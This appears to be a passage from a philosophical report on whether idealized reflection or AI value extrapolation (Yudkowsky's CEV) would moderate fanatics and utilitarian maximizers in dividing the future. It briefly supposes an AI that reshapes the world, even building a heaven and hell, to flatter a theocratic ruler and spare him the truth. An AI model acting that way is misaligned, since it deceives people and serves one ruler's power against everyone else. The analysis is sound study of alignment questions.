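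Caligula might be willing to accept a share. If he cares only about suffering, happy people in the other half of the universe are a missed opportunity for him but do no harm. His d is 0, so with the earlier figures he would accept as little as 30 percent. The difficulty would be finding decent neighbours willing to leave him alone in his share.

### Vivid facts and incompatible lives

Richard Brandt proposed a test that doesn't rely on impartiality. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he defined an irrational desire as one that would not survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which the person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind as vividly as possible. A man who hates a minority because one of its members robbed him as a child might find the hatred fading as he dwells on how untypical the robber was.

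Whether a desire survives exposure to the facts depends on how deeply it is rooted, so a hatred that parents instil early and thoroughly enough could persist however many facts the person learns. On Brandt's test, the hatred would then be rational. Vividly imagining the facts can also intensify hatred. A militant who pictures his victims in detail may soften, but the relevant facts also include what the other side did to his own village, and picturing that may make him want revenge more.

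Hare borrowed Brandt's idea for preferences about one's own future. It is then very hard to say what anyone would want if he knew indefinitely more than he does, and this leaves a lot of room for somebody else to decide it for him.

David Sobel's "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994) took the problem further, arguing that someone who knows the alternatives can't fully know some lives. One of his examples is an Amish person who is unaware of what the rest of society offers. That unawareness is part of what the life is like, so a fully informed judge can't experience it from the inside. Sobel considered having a person live the lives one after another, with amnesia in between, and recover all the memories at the end. But it is unclear what standpoint that person would then compare the lives from. Connie Rosati, in "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good"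 (1995), added that whoever compares the lives will have a particular temperament, which will affect how each life looks to them. If we alter a person enough to appreciate every life, it is no longer clear why the original person should care what the altered one concludes.

For a zealot, the two lives that matter most are one of devout certainty and one of contented unbelief. Someone who remembers being an unbeliever can't also experience faith as someone who has never doubted. The fully informed judge may therefore be unable to appreciate what the zealot most fears losing, and the zealot can fairly object if the judge then advises him to give it up. What he would want after idealized reflection could also depend on which life he sampled first, so there may be no single answer for an AI or anyone else to predict.

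### When other people's dissent is the threat

Hare's Nazi would hold his ideal even if nobody else did. *Fanaticism and Sacred Values* (Katsafanas 2019) describes a fanatic who depends much more on other people and is probably much more common.

Katsafanas begins with what he calls a true believer, someone who is unwaveringly committed to an ideal, won't subject it to rational criticism, and thinks it has some backing beyond reason. Locke, Hume and Kant took roughly these features to define fanaticism. Katsafanas objects that Pope Francis and a Buddhist sage may have all of them and still be peaceful. On his account, true believers become fanatics when they also have the fragile sense of self described earlier, identify with a group that shares the value, and think the value itself loses standing when other people don't accept it.

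The last of these matters most for sharing. Katsafanas contrasts opponents of same-sex marriage who think that allowing it makes their own marriages less sacred with the Amish and the Hasidim, who have demanding sacred values but traditionally don't mind whether outsiders hold them. The Amish can be as certain as anyone and still accept a share. The person whose value is fragile is more like the claimant who needed 80 percent of the resources, because unbelief anywhere threatens him.

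Reflection could therefore help without making anybody less devout. It would only have to convince the believer that his value doesn't depend on his neighbours' agreement. This is a smaller change than giving up the faith, although he may resist it just as hard if that agreement holds his sense of self together. Katsafanas leaves open whether a value can still support its holder's sense of self once he lets people question it. He suggests that some values are hard to be fanatical about. For example, a group that holds freedom from coercion sacred can't wholeheartedly force it on others.

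Other changes of mind would not help. Katsafanas cites Devon Arthurs, a neo-Nazi in the United States who converted to Islam and, in 2017, confessed to killing his two neo-Nazi roommates. The content of his beliefs had changed almost completely, but he was no less dangerous.

New facts may not change a fanatic's mind either. Katsafanas uses a case history from 1880 about Charles Freeman, a Massachusetts farmer and mail carrier who killed his daughter because he believed that God was testing him as he had tested Abraham. Freeman said that she would rise on the third day. When she did not, he explained that he was using "day" in the scriptural sense and didn't know how long one was. His clever answer suggests that better reasoning could give such a man better excuses. Idealized reflection is supposed to rule out excuses of this kind, but it would also have to deal with his need for them.

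Katsafanas, in *The Fanatic and the Last Man*, discusses a more optimistic, or at least more peaceful, possibility. He follows Nietzsche in thinking that critical reflection tends to weaken people's highest values, the ones that override everything else. Such values demand sacrifices, and nobody can justify one to a determined sceptic, so people who examine theirs usually become less willing to make those sacrifices. Ordinary wants, such as food and comfort, mostly survive reflection. The end point is Nietzsche's "last man", who is comfortable, agreeable and devoted to nothing.

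Nietzsche's last man would be an ideal party to a division because his wants are quickly satisfied. He would accept a small share and not trouble anyone. But Katsafanas allows that some people remain fully committed despite their doubts, and fanatics habitually keep their highest value away from criticism. Reflection of this kind would also weaken the liberal's attachment to tolerance, which is no easier to prove than the fanatic's highest value.

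### Fanatics and abolitionists

Cassam rejects the idea that fanaticism is a form of psychological fragility. His fanatic has perverted ideals and unwarranted contempt for other people's, is willing to sacrifice himself and others, and wrongly thinks his ideals are beyond doubt. He also regards every compromise as a betrayal. Here Cassam draws on the philosopher Avishai Margalit, who thinks people should refuse only "rotten" compromises, which establish or maintain a regime of cruelty and humiliation. People of principle, unlike fanatics, will bargain over the rest.

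On Cassam's definition, a fanatic won't examine his ideals and his certainty is spurious, so nobody could be a fanatic after idealized reflection. But Hare's Nazi could stop meeting this definition by examining his ideals and admitting that he might be mistaken, and still treat his victims just as badly.

Cassam's main purpose is to defend the radical abolitionists against the charge of fanaticism, which some of them proudly accepted. William Lloyd Garrison demanded the immediate and unconditional end of slavery in the United States. He was also a pacifist who admitted he was unsure of some of his opinions, invited people to change his mind and thought he could reach the consciences of even slaveholders. He was willing to ally with people who disagreed with him if he didn't have to sacrifice a principle. He made extreme demands partly as a tactic, because he thought that the more abolitionists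 asked for, the more their opponents would have to concede. Cassam calls him a radical, meaning someone who wants rapid and sweeping change and will go outside ordinary politics to get it.

Yet Garrison condemned what slaveholders did on their own land, so his view of slavery was exclusivist, as this report uses the term. Accepting half the country in return for leaving slavery alone in the other half would have been what Margalit calls a rotten compromise. Garrison was open to reflection, and he was right to reject such a deal.

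So a refusal to share doesn't show that someone has failed to reflect, and more reflection could produce more refusals. Once a man who has rarely thought about distant plantations learns how people live on them, he may find that he can no longer leave the owners alone.

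## A fanatical ruler whose wishes an AI extrapolates

An AI could extrapolate a zealot's wishes and act on the result even if he refused to reflect. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes the best-known procedure for doing this. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to extrapolate everyone on Earth together, but the procedure's effect on a zealot is easier to see if we start with one person.

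### How the AI would extrapolate one person

Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred picks box A, but the diamond is in box B. There is an obvious sense in which he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this want Fred's volition. On harder questions, an AI with a detailed model of Fred's mind could work out his volition by changing the model and seeing what the changed Fred would choose.

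The first change is that Fred "knew more", so the AI adds the diamond's location to the model. The second is that he "thought faster", which also covers thinking better. If Fred plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but would find a much simpler method after another week's thought, the AI chooses the simpler method.

The third change makes Fred more the person he wishes he were. Suppose he intends to kill a man called Steve and says he wants to do so because Steve hurts people. The AI finds that his real reason is that he hates Steve, that he thinks hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. Fred will eventually learn that no such beings exist, but the AI predicts that his wish to be rid of hatred will keep growing. With less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan, so the AI leaves the killing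 out of his volition.

This works because Fred already disapproves of his hatred. Another man might be proud of his hatred and regret only that he sometimes pities his victims. If the AI made him more like the person he wishes he were, he would lose that pity.

Yudkowsky named three things that should make the AI more cautious. Spread is unpredictability, such as when Fred might just as easily end up wanting either of two things. Muddle is self-contradiction, such as when he would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now. He might agree immediately, agree only after years of education, or never understand it.

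All three weaken the case for acting on a wish, but they count less against warnings than against positive commands. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can follow. Yudkowsky thought this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

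### When people's wishes conflict

An AI that extrapolated everyone together would also predict how people would influence one another if they "had grown up farther together", and it would act where their wishes agreed. Yudkowsky expected more agreement than one might think. Some disagreements come from factual mistakes, and he thought that hatreds tend to cancel out. Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis want opposite things, while Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone and so wanted compatible things. However, hatreds cancel out only if the people who hold them want opposite things, and if nine groups all hate a tenth, their hatreds add up.

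The AI would consider how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people hold it, so a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity could counter a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent. Strong emotions or a settled philosophy would give a wish more weight. Zealots tend to have both, so they would get some of this advantage just by being zealots, much as, under Hare's theory, the believers could strengthen their case by hating the chapel more.

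Another rule in Yudkowsky's scheme would hold exclusivists back. It takes little agreement to rule out a narrow range of futures, but a lot to steer everyone into a narrow range. People who object to a single kind of atrocity are asking to rule out very little. An exclusivist who objects to most of what his neighbours might do is in effect demanding one narrow kind of future, so he would need nearly everyone to agree with him.

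Yudkowsky reconsidered these rules two days after writing them, before he had published them. He decided that a strong enough agreement should perhaps be able to rewrite the whole procedure without compromising with anyone, because a permanent rule requiring compromise would be almost impossible to remove. He also decided against starting with a system in which each person's volition governs their own life. He argued that people could later move from a collective system to an individual one, but could not move back.

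So the scheme guarantees nobody a share, though extrapolated humanity might choose to divide the future. Yudkowsky accepted that if 80 percent of people turned out to be selfish after extrapolation, they might vote to cut out the other 20 percent, and he called this "a real possibility". He would let the programmers, or a judge they appointed, switch the AI off before it acted, but he would not let them add rights for the minority. If people's wishes did not cohere at all, the AI should stop rather than guess, because there would be nothing that humanity wanted in the relevant sense.

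### Al-Qaeda's programmers

People sometimes asked Yudkowsky what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers wrote a superintelligent AI. He first answered that it would cover the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an, because the programmers, like most people, would get the engineering wrong. But he also considered terrorists who were good enough engineers to succeed. He supposed that they would have to be unusually careful, and so might worry about mistakes in their morality as well as in their code.

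In Yudkowsky's story, one of these terrorists asks what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew who was building a superintelligence, to keep even him from ruining the future of Islam. The programmer would ignore advice to follow the Qur'an, but he might listen to advice that he would also want the terrorists to follow, such as to extrapolate what everyone in the world would want if they knew more. The terrorists can accept this because they expect that everyone who knew more would be a Muslim, and Yudkowsky can accept it because he expects a different result. One of his aims was to avoid giving people a reason to fight over the first superintelligence's instructions, and they have less reason to fight if the instructions don't specify whose values it should follow.

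The agreement depends on nobody finding out too early who is right. Yudkowsky discussed appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop the AI. Yudkowsky would advise the terrorists to be very careful with this step. He wanted them to "think of Islam triumphant" and "not be tempted to meddle", as they might be if they discovered that everyone would end up an atheist.

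In the earlier bargaining example, war was worth 0.30 to each of two tolerant claimants. Suppose each is 80 percent sure that extrapolation will vindicate it and give it everything. Each then values the scheme at 0.80 and prefers it to war, although they can't both be right. If a reliable forecast now gives the first claimant a 95 percent chance, the second values the scheme at 0.05 and would rather fight. Overconfidence about being right can therefore make this deal possible, whereas overconfidence about winning a war could make a deal impossible in the earlier model.

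If a terrorist who had really accepted that he might be wrong learned that careful thought would make him an atheist, he would take this as evidence about God. Yudkowsky's worry about peeking suggests that he didn't expect even his unusually thoughtful terrorists to respond this way.

His argument also assumes that anyone able to build such an AI would have learned some humility. The LessWrong essay on ideological fanaticism replies in a footnote that fanatics could steal or adapt someone else's system. Even regimes that do their own engineering can keep their dogmas separate from that work. Nazi Germany developed the V-2 rocket and the Soviet Union developed nuclear weapons, but neither became noticeably humbler about its ideology.

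Yudkowsky warned in 2004 that he might scrap the idea the following year. The LessWrong essay calls it largely outdated, but uses it to illustrate the broader and still current idea that an AI should serve the preferences people would have after reflection.

### A theocrat in 2040

The essay tests this idea on an imaginary leader of a theocratic state who gets access to superintelligent AI in 2040. He has overseen the torture and execution of thousands, sponsored terrorist organisations around the world, and allowed the rape of female political prisoners before their execution to ensure their damnation. The AI will do what he would want after idealized reflection, so everyone else has to hope that such reflection would change what he wants.

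The argument that he would not is based on how he has lived. He has put enforcing his own religious interpretation above everything else and has shown little interest in whether it is true. If this is what he cares about most, his deepest wish may be for vindication, and he would then rather make the world fit his beliefs than correct them. The essay compares him to Yigal Amir, who assassinated the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995, apparently in part because he wanted to make predictions in the Torah come true.

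Learning the truth would also be terrible for him. The AI would have to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities and that his enemies were largely right. The essay suggests that an AI acting in his interests might spare him this by changing the world to fit his beliefs. At the extreme, it might build the heaven and hell his scripture describes, fill both, and let him think God had made them.

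This part of the argument is weaker than it looks, because it confuses what would be pleasant for the ruler with what he would want if he were informed. In Yudkowsky's procedure, the AI gives the facts to a model of the ruler and sees what the model chooses. The ruler himself may never learn them. Fred might be miserable to learn that box A is empty, but that is no reason to think he wants an empty box. The essay's objection does apply to an AI that only protects the ruler's feelings or flatters him.

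The other two steps are harder to answer. The ruler may reject the idea that knowing more should change what he believes, because he thinks God's word cannot be improved and any change would be heresy. And while Fred wanted to be free of hatred, the ruler may want to be more devout, more zealous, and free of the doubts that sometimes keep him awake. If so, an AI that makes him more the person he wishes he were will make him more fanatical.

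### Would correcting his facts be enough?

The best reply is that the ruler's wishes depend on his beliefs about the world. He wants to do what God commands, and he wants to torture people only because he thinks God commands it. If God does not, torturing people won't fulfill his wish to obey God, and the informed version of him will see that.

One could ask him whether he would want the law enforced even if God had never given it. If he says no, his wish depends on a factual claim, and he could lose the wish by learning that the claim is false. If he says yes, he is attached to the law itself, much like Hare's fully informed fanatic, whose mind no discovery could change. He may also refuse to discuss the question. Yudkowsky describes a version of Fred who won't consider that the diamond might be in box B or say what should happen if he is wrong, but would still be indignant to find box A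 empty. Yudkowsky considers this Fred muddled, which makes Fred's stated choice a weaker guide to what he wants. The ruler could fairly be called muddled too, if he would be equally indignant to learn that he had killed thousands of people for a forged verse.

Most believers would probably say no, at least in private. So the reply has force, and it is the main reason to think that extrapolation might moderate a theocrat. But it works only if the AI treats the truth of the scripture as an open question. The ruler may allow only constrained reflection, in which he can correct any belief except his belief in the scripture. Suppose his courts execute people for spying and for leaving the faith. With full information, he would learn that many of the supposed spies were innocent, and he might let them go. He would have no such reason to spare the people who had left the faith, because they did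 leave it, and he would also learn about others his police had missed.

Removing the constraint does not settle everything either. An AI can establish that a manuscript is centuries younger than its defenders claim, or that a prophecy failed, but it can't inspect the afterlife. How far a failed prophecy should reduce someone's trust in a revelation depends on how much he trusted it to begin with, and stipulating that he "knew more" doesn't determine what that initial trust should be. Somebody has to decide what the AI will treat as known. If the ruler's own engineers decide, they may give scripture priority, and the AI's model of a ruler who "knew more" would then only add more scripture to his beliefs.

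The essay suggests, again in a footnote, that one might persuade some fanatics to accept an honest procedure by telling them that if they are right, more knowledge can only vindicate them. Yudkowsky offered his terrorists the same bait. It would appeal most to a ruler who was sincerely certain, and he might agree before understanding the risk, which a ruler with private doubts would see at once.

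### Who chooses the procedure

Even with honest engineers, the order of the steps could decide the result. Suppose the evidence against the ruler's scripture is overwhelming to anyone willing to look at it. If the AI first gives its model of the ruler the facts, the model loses its faith. It then has no reason to want to be more zealous, because the ruler wanted that only to please God. It may end up with ordinary wants and accept a small share of the universe. If the AI first makes the model as unwavering as the ruler wishes to be, the model will treat each of the same facts as a test of faith and be at least as hostile to other people's temples as he is now.

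Yudkowsky thought programmers might try two orders of evaluation and keep the one that produced agreement among people, but he warned against searching through many procedures for a result they liked. For a whole population, agreement is at least some reason to prefer one order. It doesn't help choose an order for a single ruler, because the model of that ruler will give a firm answer under either one.

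Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to extrapolate people "as we wish that extrapolated", leaving out any desire that a person would not want counted. The AI would therefore ignore Fred's unwanted hatred of Steve. But the ruler would surely want it to ignore his doubts, and he might regard a version of himself who had lost his faith as a victim of the devil, with no right to speak for him.

There may be no fact about which idealized version of the ruler speaks for him. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses the view that something is valuable for a person if, and because, that person would favour it after some process of idealization. He objects that people can't forever try to approximate their idealized selves, and that they have to create themselves by choosing. A hypothetical self has authority over a person only if that person gives it some. For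 most people this is liberating, but it also lets the ruler follow his most zealous hypothetical self and ignore the rest. Other people can still object to his choice, but only on their own behalf. They can't claim to be telling him what he really wants.

Wei Dai, who writes about AI and philosophy on LessWrong, raises a different problem in "Morality is Scary". He argues that people form their moral values largely through competition for status. If he is right, the people we wish we were may be the people our group admires, and a militant movement might most admire whoever makes the most extreme demands. During Mao's Cultural Revolution, people competed to prove their commitment by going further than everyone else. An AI that predicted what such a movement would want after its members had grown up together for another thousand years might predict a thousand years of this competition. Yudkowsky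 allowed for leaving out social pressures that aren't worth extrapolating, such as trash-talk television, but he left that judgment to the extrapolated people, who in this case would be the competitors.

The reasons to distrust a fanatic's reflection may also apply to that of decent people. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith (2024) asks how much people's values differ, and whether they would still differ after reflection. The question worries people who think that value is fragile, meaning that a powerful AI pursuing slightly wrong values would produce a nearly worthless future. If they are right and people's reflective values differ even slightly, each person has reason to fear everybody else's. In his next essay, Carlsmith describes how thinking about AI risk tends to build towards seeing more and more agents, including humans, as too untrustworthy to shape the universe by the values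 they would hold on reflection.

Someone whose distrust of fanatics leads him to accept this reasoning fully ends up with a totalizing view of his own. If he thinks that a future run on his neighbour's values would be nearly worthless, he has reason to want as much of the universe as he can get, however kind the neighbour is. He could still leave the neighbour a galaxy, since he expects it to be wasted rather than filled with horrors, but he will do so grudgingly.

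### What people say they want now

The ruler is imaginary, and people like him might be very rare. The LessWrong essay tries to estimate how common one of the more alarming parts of his outlook is, using a survey of 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The survey asked about extreme, eternal punishment, including whether respondents wanted hell to exist if it had to be created. The analysis covers only the 1,084 respondents, about a third, who passed two attention checks, said they had answered honestly and met a few other conditions.

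In the essay, people count as consistent only if they agreed with such a statement, chose "forever" when asked separately how long the punishment should last, and said elsewhere that at least 1 percent of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever. On the question about creating hell, 11 to 14 percent met this standard in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, and 19 to 25 percent did in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. People who wanted hell also tended to score higher on sadism and on several statements typical of fanatics, although these correlations were modest (about 0.25 to 0.37).

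Anyone who meant these answers would find it very hard to accept a share, because he would want his enemies to suffer and they would be living comfortably in their half of the universe.

Most of them probably didn't mean it. The questions were abstract, the samples did not represent their countries, and some people may have clicked through quickly to show that they disapprove of evil. In Pakistan, 51 percent agreed with creating hell, 25 percent also chose "forever", and only 10.5 percent met all the conditions. Only 13 percent of the Pakistani respondents had passed the checks. The essay's caveats cover most of these problems, and the exact percentages are probably unreliable. It would still be surprising if the true figure were zero.

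Respondents also had perhaps a minute to think. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky opens his book *Behave* with a detailed fantasy about making Hitler suffer, and is adamant that he would never want to act on it. In a hurry, he might have given the same answer as someone who would. Reflection could separate the two, but these quick answers can't show how many people are of each kind. The result from China, where most people are not religious, does suggest that correcting people's beliefs about God would not remove every wish for eternal punishment.

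The essay also cites data on whether people think they should follow evidence. In a 2020 study by Pennycook and colleagues, about 19 percent of participants leaned towards disagreeing with statements such as the claim that people should always consider evidence against their beliefs. In the World Values Survey, more than half of Iranians and over 90 percent of Pakistanis said that the only acceptable religion is their own. These are present attitudes too, but if an AI extrapolates people only as they wish it to, these attitudes will determine whether it gives them evidence against their beliefs.

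## Impartial maximizers after long reflection

A total utilitarian, who wants as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, lacks the traits that would make a theocrat hard to correct. But like the theocrat, she wants every galaxy. If people leave one as scenery, or fill it with pleasant lives when they could have created far better ones, she considers most of it wasted. There is a reasonable case that long reflection would produce more people like her.

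### Why there might be more of them

Impartial concern for others has no natural stopping point. If a stranger's pain matters as much as a neighbour's, it is hard to explain why it should matter less in a million years or in another galaxy. If it is also good to add a happy person to the world, no number of happy people is enough. This last step is the most doubtful, because many people want to make others happy without wanting to increase the number of happy people, and they can still be impartial about everyone who exists.

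People may also refuse to act on the conclusions they reach through reflection. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give the example of buying a birthday present for your partner. Most people would still buy the present even if, after countless years of thought, they found no justification for giving their partner's interests any special weight.

Wealth could have a similar effect to reflection without changing anyone's values. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people's selfish wants usually run out faster than their altruistic ones. Suppose a woman gets 100 × ln(x) satisfaction from spending x units of money on herself, and 1 from each unit she gives to strangers. An extra unit spent on herself adds about 100/x, which is more than she gets from giving until x reaches 100. If she has 50 units, she keeps them all and looks entirely selfish.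 If she has a million, she still keeps only 100 and gives away 99.99 percent. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect decision-makers after advanced AI to be millions or billions of times richer than people today.

Existing billionaires don't behave much like this. Forethought estimates that they own about $16 trillion, which might earn $800 billion a year, and that they give away around $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of that income. This suggests that rich people readily find new things to want, but the evidence is weak, since someone with a few billion dollars is still poor compared with someone who owns a galaxy.

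The wants that remain don't have to be altruistic either, as the example of collecting galaxies showed. A person might also want more galaxy-sized art installations than his rival has. If two people each want more than the other, no division can satisfy both. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that altruists would be about ten times as common among people with linear preferences as among people in general. On that guess, if one person in a thousand were an altruist, 99 percent of the people with linear preferences would still not be altruists.

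### Utilitarians who disagree about happiness

Even if reflection made everyone a classical utilitarian, they would still have to decide what to fill the galaxies with. They would need to agree on what happiness is, which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including ones nobody has had yet. Forethought calls these choices "free parameters". Derek Parfit observed that the pleasures of quenching a thirst, solving a problem and reading a tragedy have no distinctive quality in common, so it isn't obvious what a utilitarian should maximize.

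These disagreements matter little today because almost any utilitarian would start by curing diseases. They would matter much more to people who could design minds from scratch. Someone who wants to maximize pleasure might create minds that feel undifferentiated bliss and have hardly any desires. Someone who wants to satisfy as many desires as possible would think this outcome close to worthless.

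Forethought compares reflection to walking. Two people who start together will still be near each other after ten metres, but after 100 miles, small differences in direction will leave them far apart. If their paths are random, the expected distance between them grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection leaves them ten times as far apart on average. The paths might not be random, because good arguments might pull people in the same direction. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that shared human nature could pull strongly enough to make people agree on one exact kind of experience out of an astronomical number.

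Moral truths, if there are any, might do better, although people could still ignore them. According to the essay, the true morality would probably strike most people as strange. If believing a moral claim always motivates people to act on it, they may avoid learning the truth, as people avoid lectures about giving to charity.

### Good trades and bad ones

A utilitarian may find it easier to make a deal with an ordinary person than with another utilitarian. To put numbers on Forethought's Milky Way trade, suppose there are 1,000 galaxies, and a group with common-sense values has a claim to 90 percent of each, while a utilitarian minority has a claim to the other 10 percent. The common-sense group wants a pleasant civilization in the Milky Way and has little use for other galaxies. The utilitarians trade their tenth of the Milky Way for the common-sense group's share of the other 999 galaxies.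 They now have 99.9 percent of everything instead of 10 percent, and the common-sense group has all of the Milky Way.

The two sides gain from trade because they value different places. They could also trade if one wants resources sooner or is more willing to take a distant galaxy that aliens may already have settled.

The trade requires the common-sense group not to mind what the utilitarians do. In a *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse describes a person who would be satisfied if his own part of the universe were as he liked and the rest contained nothing he found morally repugnant. If that person finds 999 galaxies of mindless bliss repugnant, the utilitarians may have to fill them with something else.

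Two utilitarians with different targets have less to offer each other. Suppose each holds half the galaxies, one wants to fill them with rapture and the other with serenity, and each thinks the other's choice is worth almost nothing. If they keep to their own halves, each gets 50 percent of the value it would get from having all of them. They can improve on this only with what MacAskill and Moorhouse call a hybrid good, something that both value highly. For example, someone who cares only about bliss and someone who cares mostly about wisdom could together create beings that are very blissful and very wise.

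If these beings are worth 80 percent of the ideal on both views, creating them everywhere gives each side 80 percent instead of the 50 it would get from an even split. If they are worth only 40 percent, both sides do better with the split. For both sides to gain, a hybrid has to be worth more than half of the ideal to each, even when one side is much larger. Suppose the shares are 90 and 10 percent, and a hybrid is worth 80 percent to both sides. If they used half of the galaxies for the larger side's ideal and half for the hybrid, the larger side would still get 90 percent (50 plus 40), and the smaller side would get 40 percent instead of 10.

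Forethought calls two views resource-compatible if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. It thinks this is unlikely when both views are linear and have exact targets, because, for the same resources, most experiences would be worth less than half as much as the best ones. For example, if one view values rapture and the other serenity, a compromise between them would probably be a mediocre example of each.

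### Accepting a share without gaining from trade

The utilitarian who wants rapture and the one who wants serenity will agree not to fight, but they gain little else from bargaining. Each considers the other's half wasted but harmless, so with the odds and losses from fighting used earlier, each would accept any share above 30 percent.

This changes if the neighbours cause suffering. People slaughter about 200 million chickens a day, and future societies might create digital servants with miserable lives. A total utilitarian counts this suffering as bad wherever it happens, so she may care a great deal about what happens in the other half. Forethought is fairly optimistic about such cases. If most people care little about digital minds, and treating them well takes few resources, the minority who care should be able to trade for better treatment.

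But anyone who would give up resources to prevent suffering is vulnerable to threats to cause it. In one of the essay's examples, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her resources. Bob's resources may then go to something he thinks is worthless, and he would have been better off if Alice had never existed.

Even a few threats that people carry out could be disastrous. If carrying them out uses 1 percent of all resources to create suffering, and suffering counts as much as happiness, the value of the future falls from 100 to 98. If suffering counts a hundred times as much, it falls to −1. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they haven't studied threats in much depth, and they doubt that everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented them. A utilitarian who expects extortion has a reason to want her rivals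 weak, even if she doesn't object to their way of life.

She may also conclude that, if nobody else will ever share her exact values, she should get as much power as possible. Forethought replies that this is a poor plan for most people. A very successful person who starts with a billionth of the world's power might multiply it by 100 over a lifetime. On the essay's numbers, this would add about a millionth of the value the future would have if that person had all the power. If many people's values would in fact converge, the same person could do more good by helping everyone reach a better future. This advice is sensible for someone with little power, but it doesn't apply to a ruler or the head of an AI company, who could multiply their power enormously.

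### If she still has doubts

Reflection might leave people unsure which moral theory is right. Whether a maximizer with such doubts would concede more depends on how she deals with them.

Suppose that after long reflection she is 80 percent confident in total utilitarianism and 20 percent confident in a common-sense view on which seizing everything is wrong. She has three options, each scored from 0 to 100 under each theory.

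| Option | Total utilitarianism | Common-sense view |
|---|---|---|
| Take everything | 100 | 0 |
| Leave rivals 5 percent | 95 | 80 |
| Split evenly | 50 | 100 |

One method is for the maximizer to multiply each option's score under each theory by her confidence in that theory, then choose the option with the highest total. If taking everything totals 80, leaving her rivals 5 percent totals 92, and splitting evenly totals 60, she leaves them 5 percent.

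These totals assume that a point on one theory matters as much as a point on the other. A utilitarian would object that her theory is about trillions of lives, while the common-sense view is about fair play between two groups. If each utilitarian point counts a thousand times as much, she should take everything. Under this method, even someone who is 95 percent sure that the common-sense view is right should then act like a maximizer, because taking everything scores 5,000 and leaving 5 percent scores only 4,826.

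Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, call this problem fanaticism, in the decision theorists' sense. They develop an alternative that the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) had sketched as a metaphor. Each moral theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to a person's confidence in it. Before voting, the delegates bargain as if a lottery would decide the outcome, with each option's chance equal to its share of the vote.

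In the example, 80 utilitarian delegates face 20 common-sense delegates. Without a deal, there is an 80 percent chance that the decision-maker takes everything and a 20 percent chance that she splits evenly. By their own scores, the utilitarians can expect 90 and the common-sense delegates 20. Leaving rivals 5 percent raises those scores to 95 and 80, so all 100 delegates vote for it. A theory doesn't get more delegates even if the stakes are higher on its view. If the utilitarians had only 5 delegates, the result would be close to an even split.

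The parliament seems much better for her rivals, but its choices can be inconsistent. If it is divided equally among three theories, it can choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Newberry and Ord accept that this is a major defect, and they cite a result by Nick Beckstead suggesting that a method can hardly avoid fanaticism without some such inconsistency. Since idealized reflection is supposed to remove inconsistencies, it might lead people to give up the parliament for a method that favours maximizers.

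Requiring both theories' scores to have the same range, as in the table, would also protect the common-sense view. MacAskill (2025) rejects a similar rule in *Better Futures*, a series written partly with Moorhouse. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under the rule, this discovery would have cut the weight of each life on an unbounded theory to less than a billionth of its previous value, which seems absurd. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that theories with no upper limit on value should, if anything, count for more when people choose between good futures. They also mention the reply that such theories should have very little influence in our world because, by their own standards, it would be better for them to have influence in possible worlds where even more value is available.

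The effect of her doubt also depends on what she is unsure about. If she is only unsure whether rapture or serenity is better, she has no reason to think that taking everything is wrong. This kind of doubt makes her willing to accept a smaller share only if her rivals are doing something she might turn out to value. If a neighbour fills his galaxies with serenity, and she thinks they are worth a fifth as much as hers in expectation, her hostility is, in effect, slightly negative, and the smallest share she will accept falls from 30 to 25 percent.

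### What philosophers think

Nobody has gone through idealized reflection, but professional philosophers have at least spent longer than most people thinking about morality. If such thinking reliably turned people into maximizers, many philosophers would probably be maximizers.

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports a 2020 survey completed by 1,785 of the 7,685 philosophers invited from around the world. On normative ethics, 37 percent accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, 32 percent deontology (the view that some acts are wrong even if they have better consequences), and 31 percent consequentialism. Respondents could endorse more than one view, and 21 percent endorsed consequentialism alone. Total utilitarians are only some of the consequentialists, so they must be a minority of respondents.

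Other answers support the same conclusion. Thirteen percent of respondents said they would enter an "experience machine", which would give them whatever experiences they liked but cut them off from reality, and 77 percent said they would not. Only 22 percent would push a man off a footbridge to save five others from a runaway trolley, although 63 percent would divert the trolley onto a side track where it would kill one person.

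The survey is some evidence that reflection doesn't lead most people to utilitarianism, and stronger evidence that it doesn't lead them all to the same view. But fewer than a quarter of those invited completed it, it covered only philosophers who work in English-speaking countries or publish in English, and people with unusual moral views may be more likely to become philosophers. It also can't show how anyone's views changed with reflection, or what philosophers would conclude if they reflected for much longer than a career of a few decades and were deciding what to do with a galaxy.

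Their judgments also depend on things that shouldn't matter. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated two versions of the trolley problem. In one, someone flips a switch to divert a runaway boxcar towards one person. In the other, someone pushes a man into its path, or drops him there through a trapdoor.

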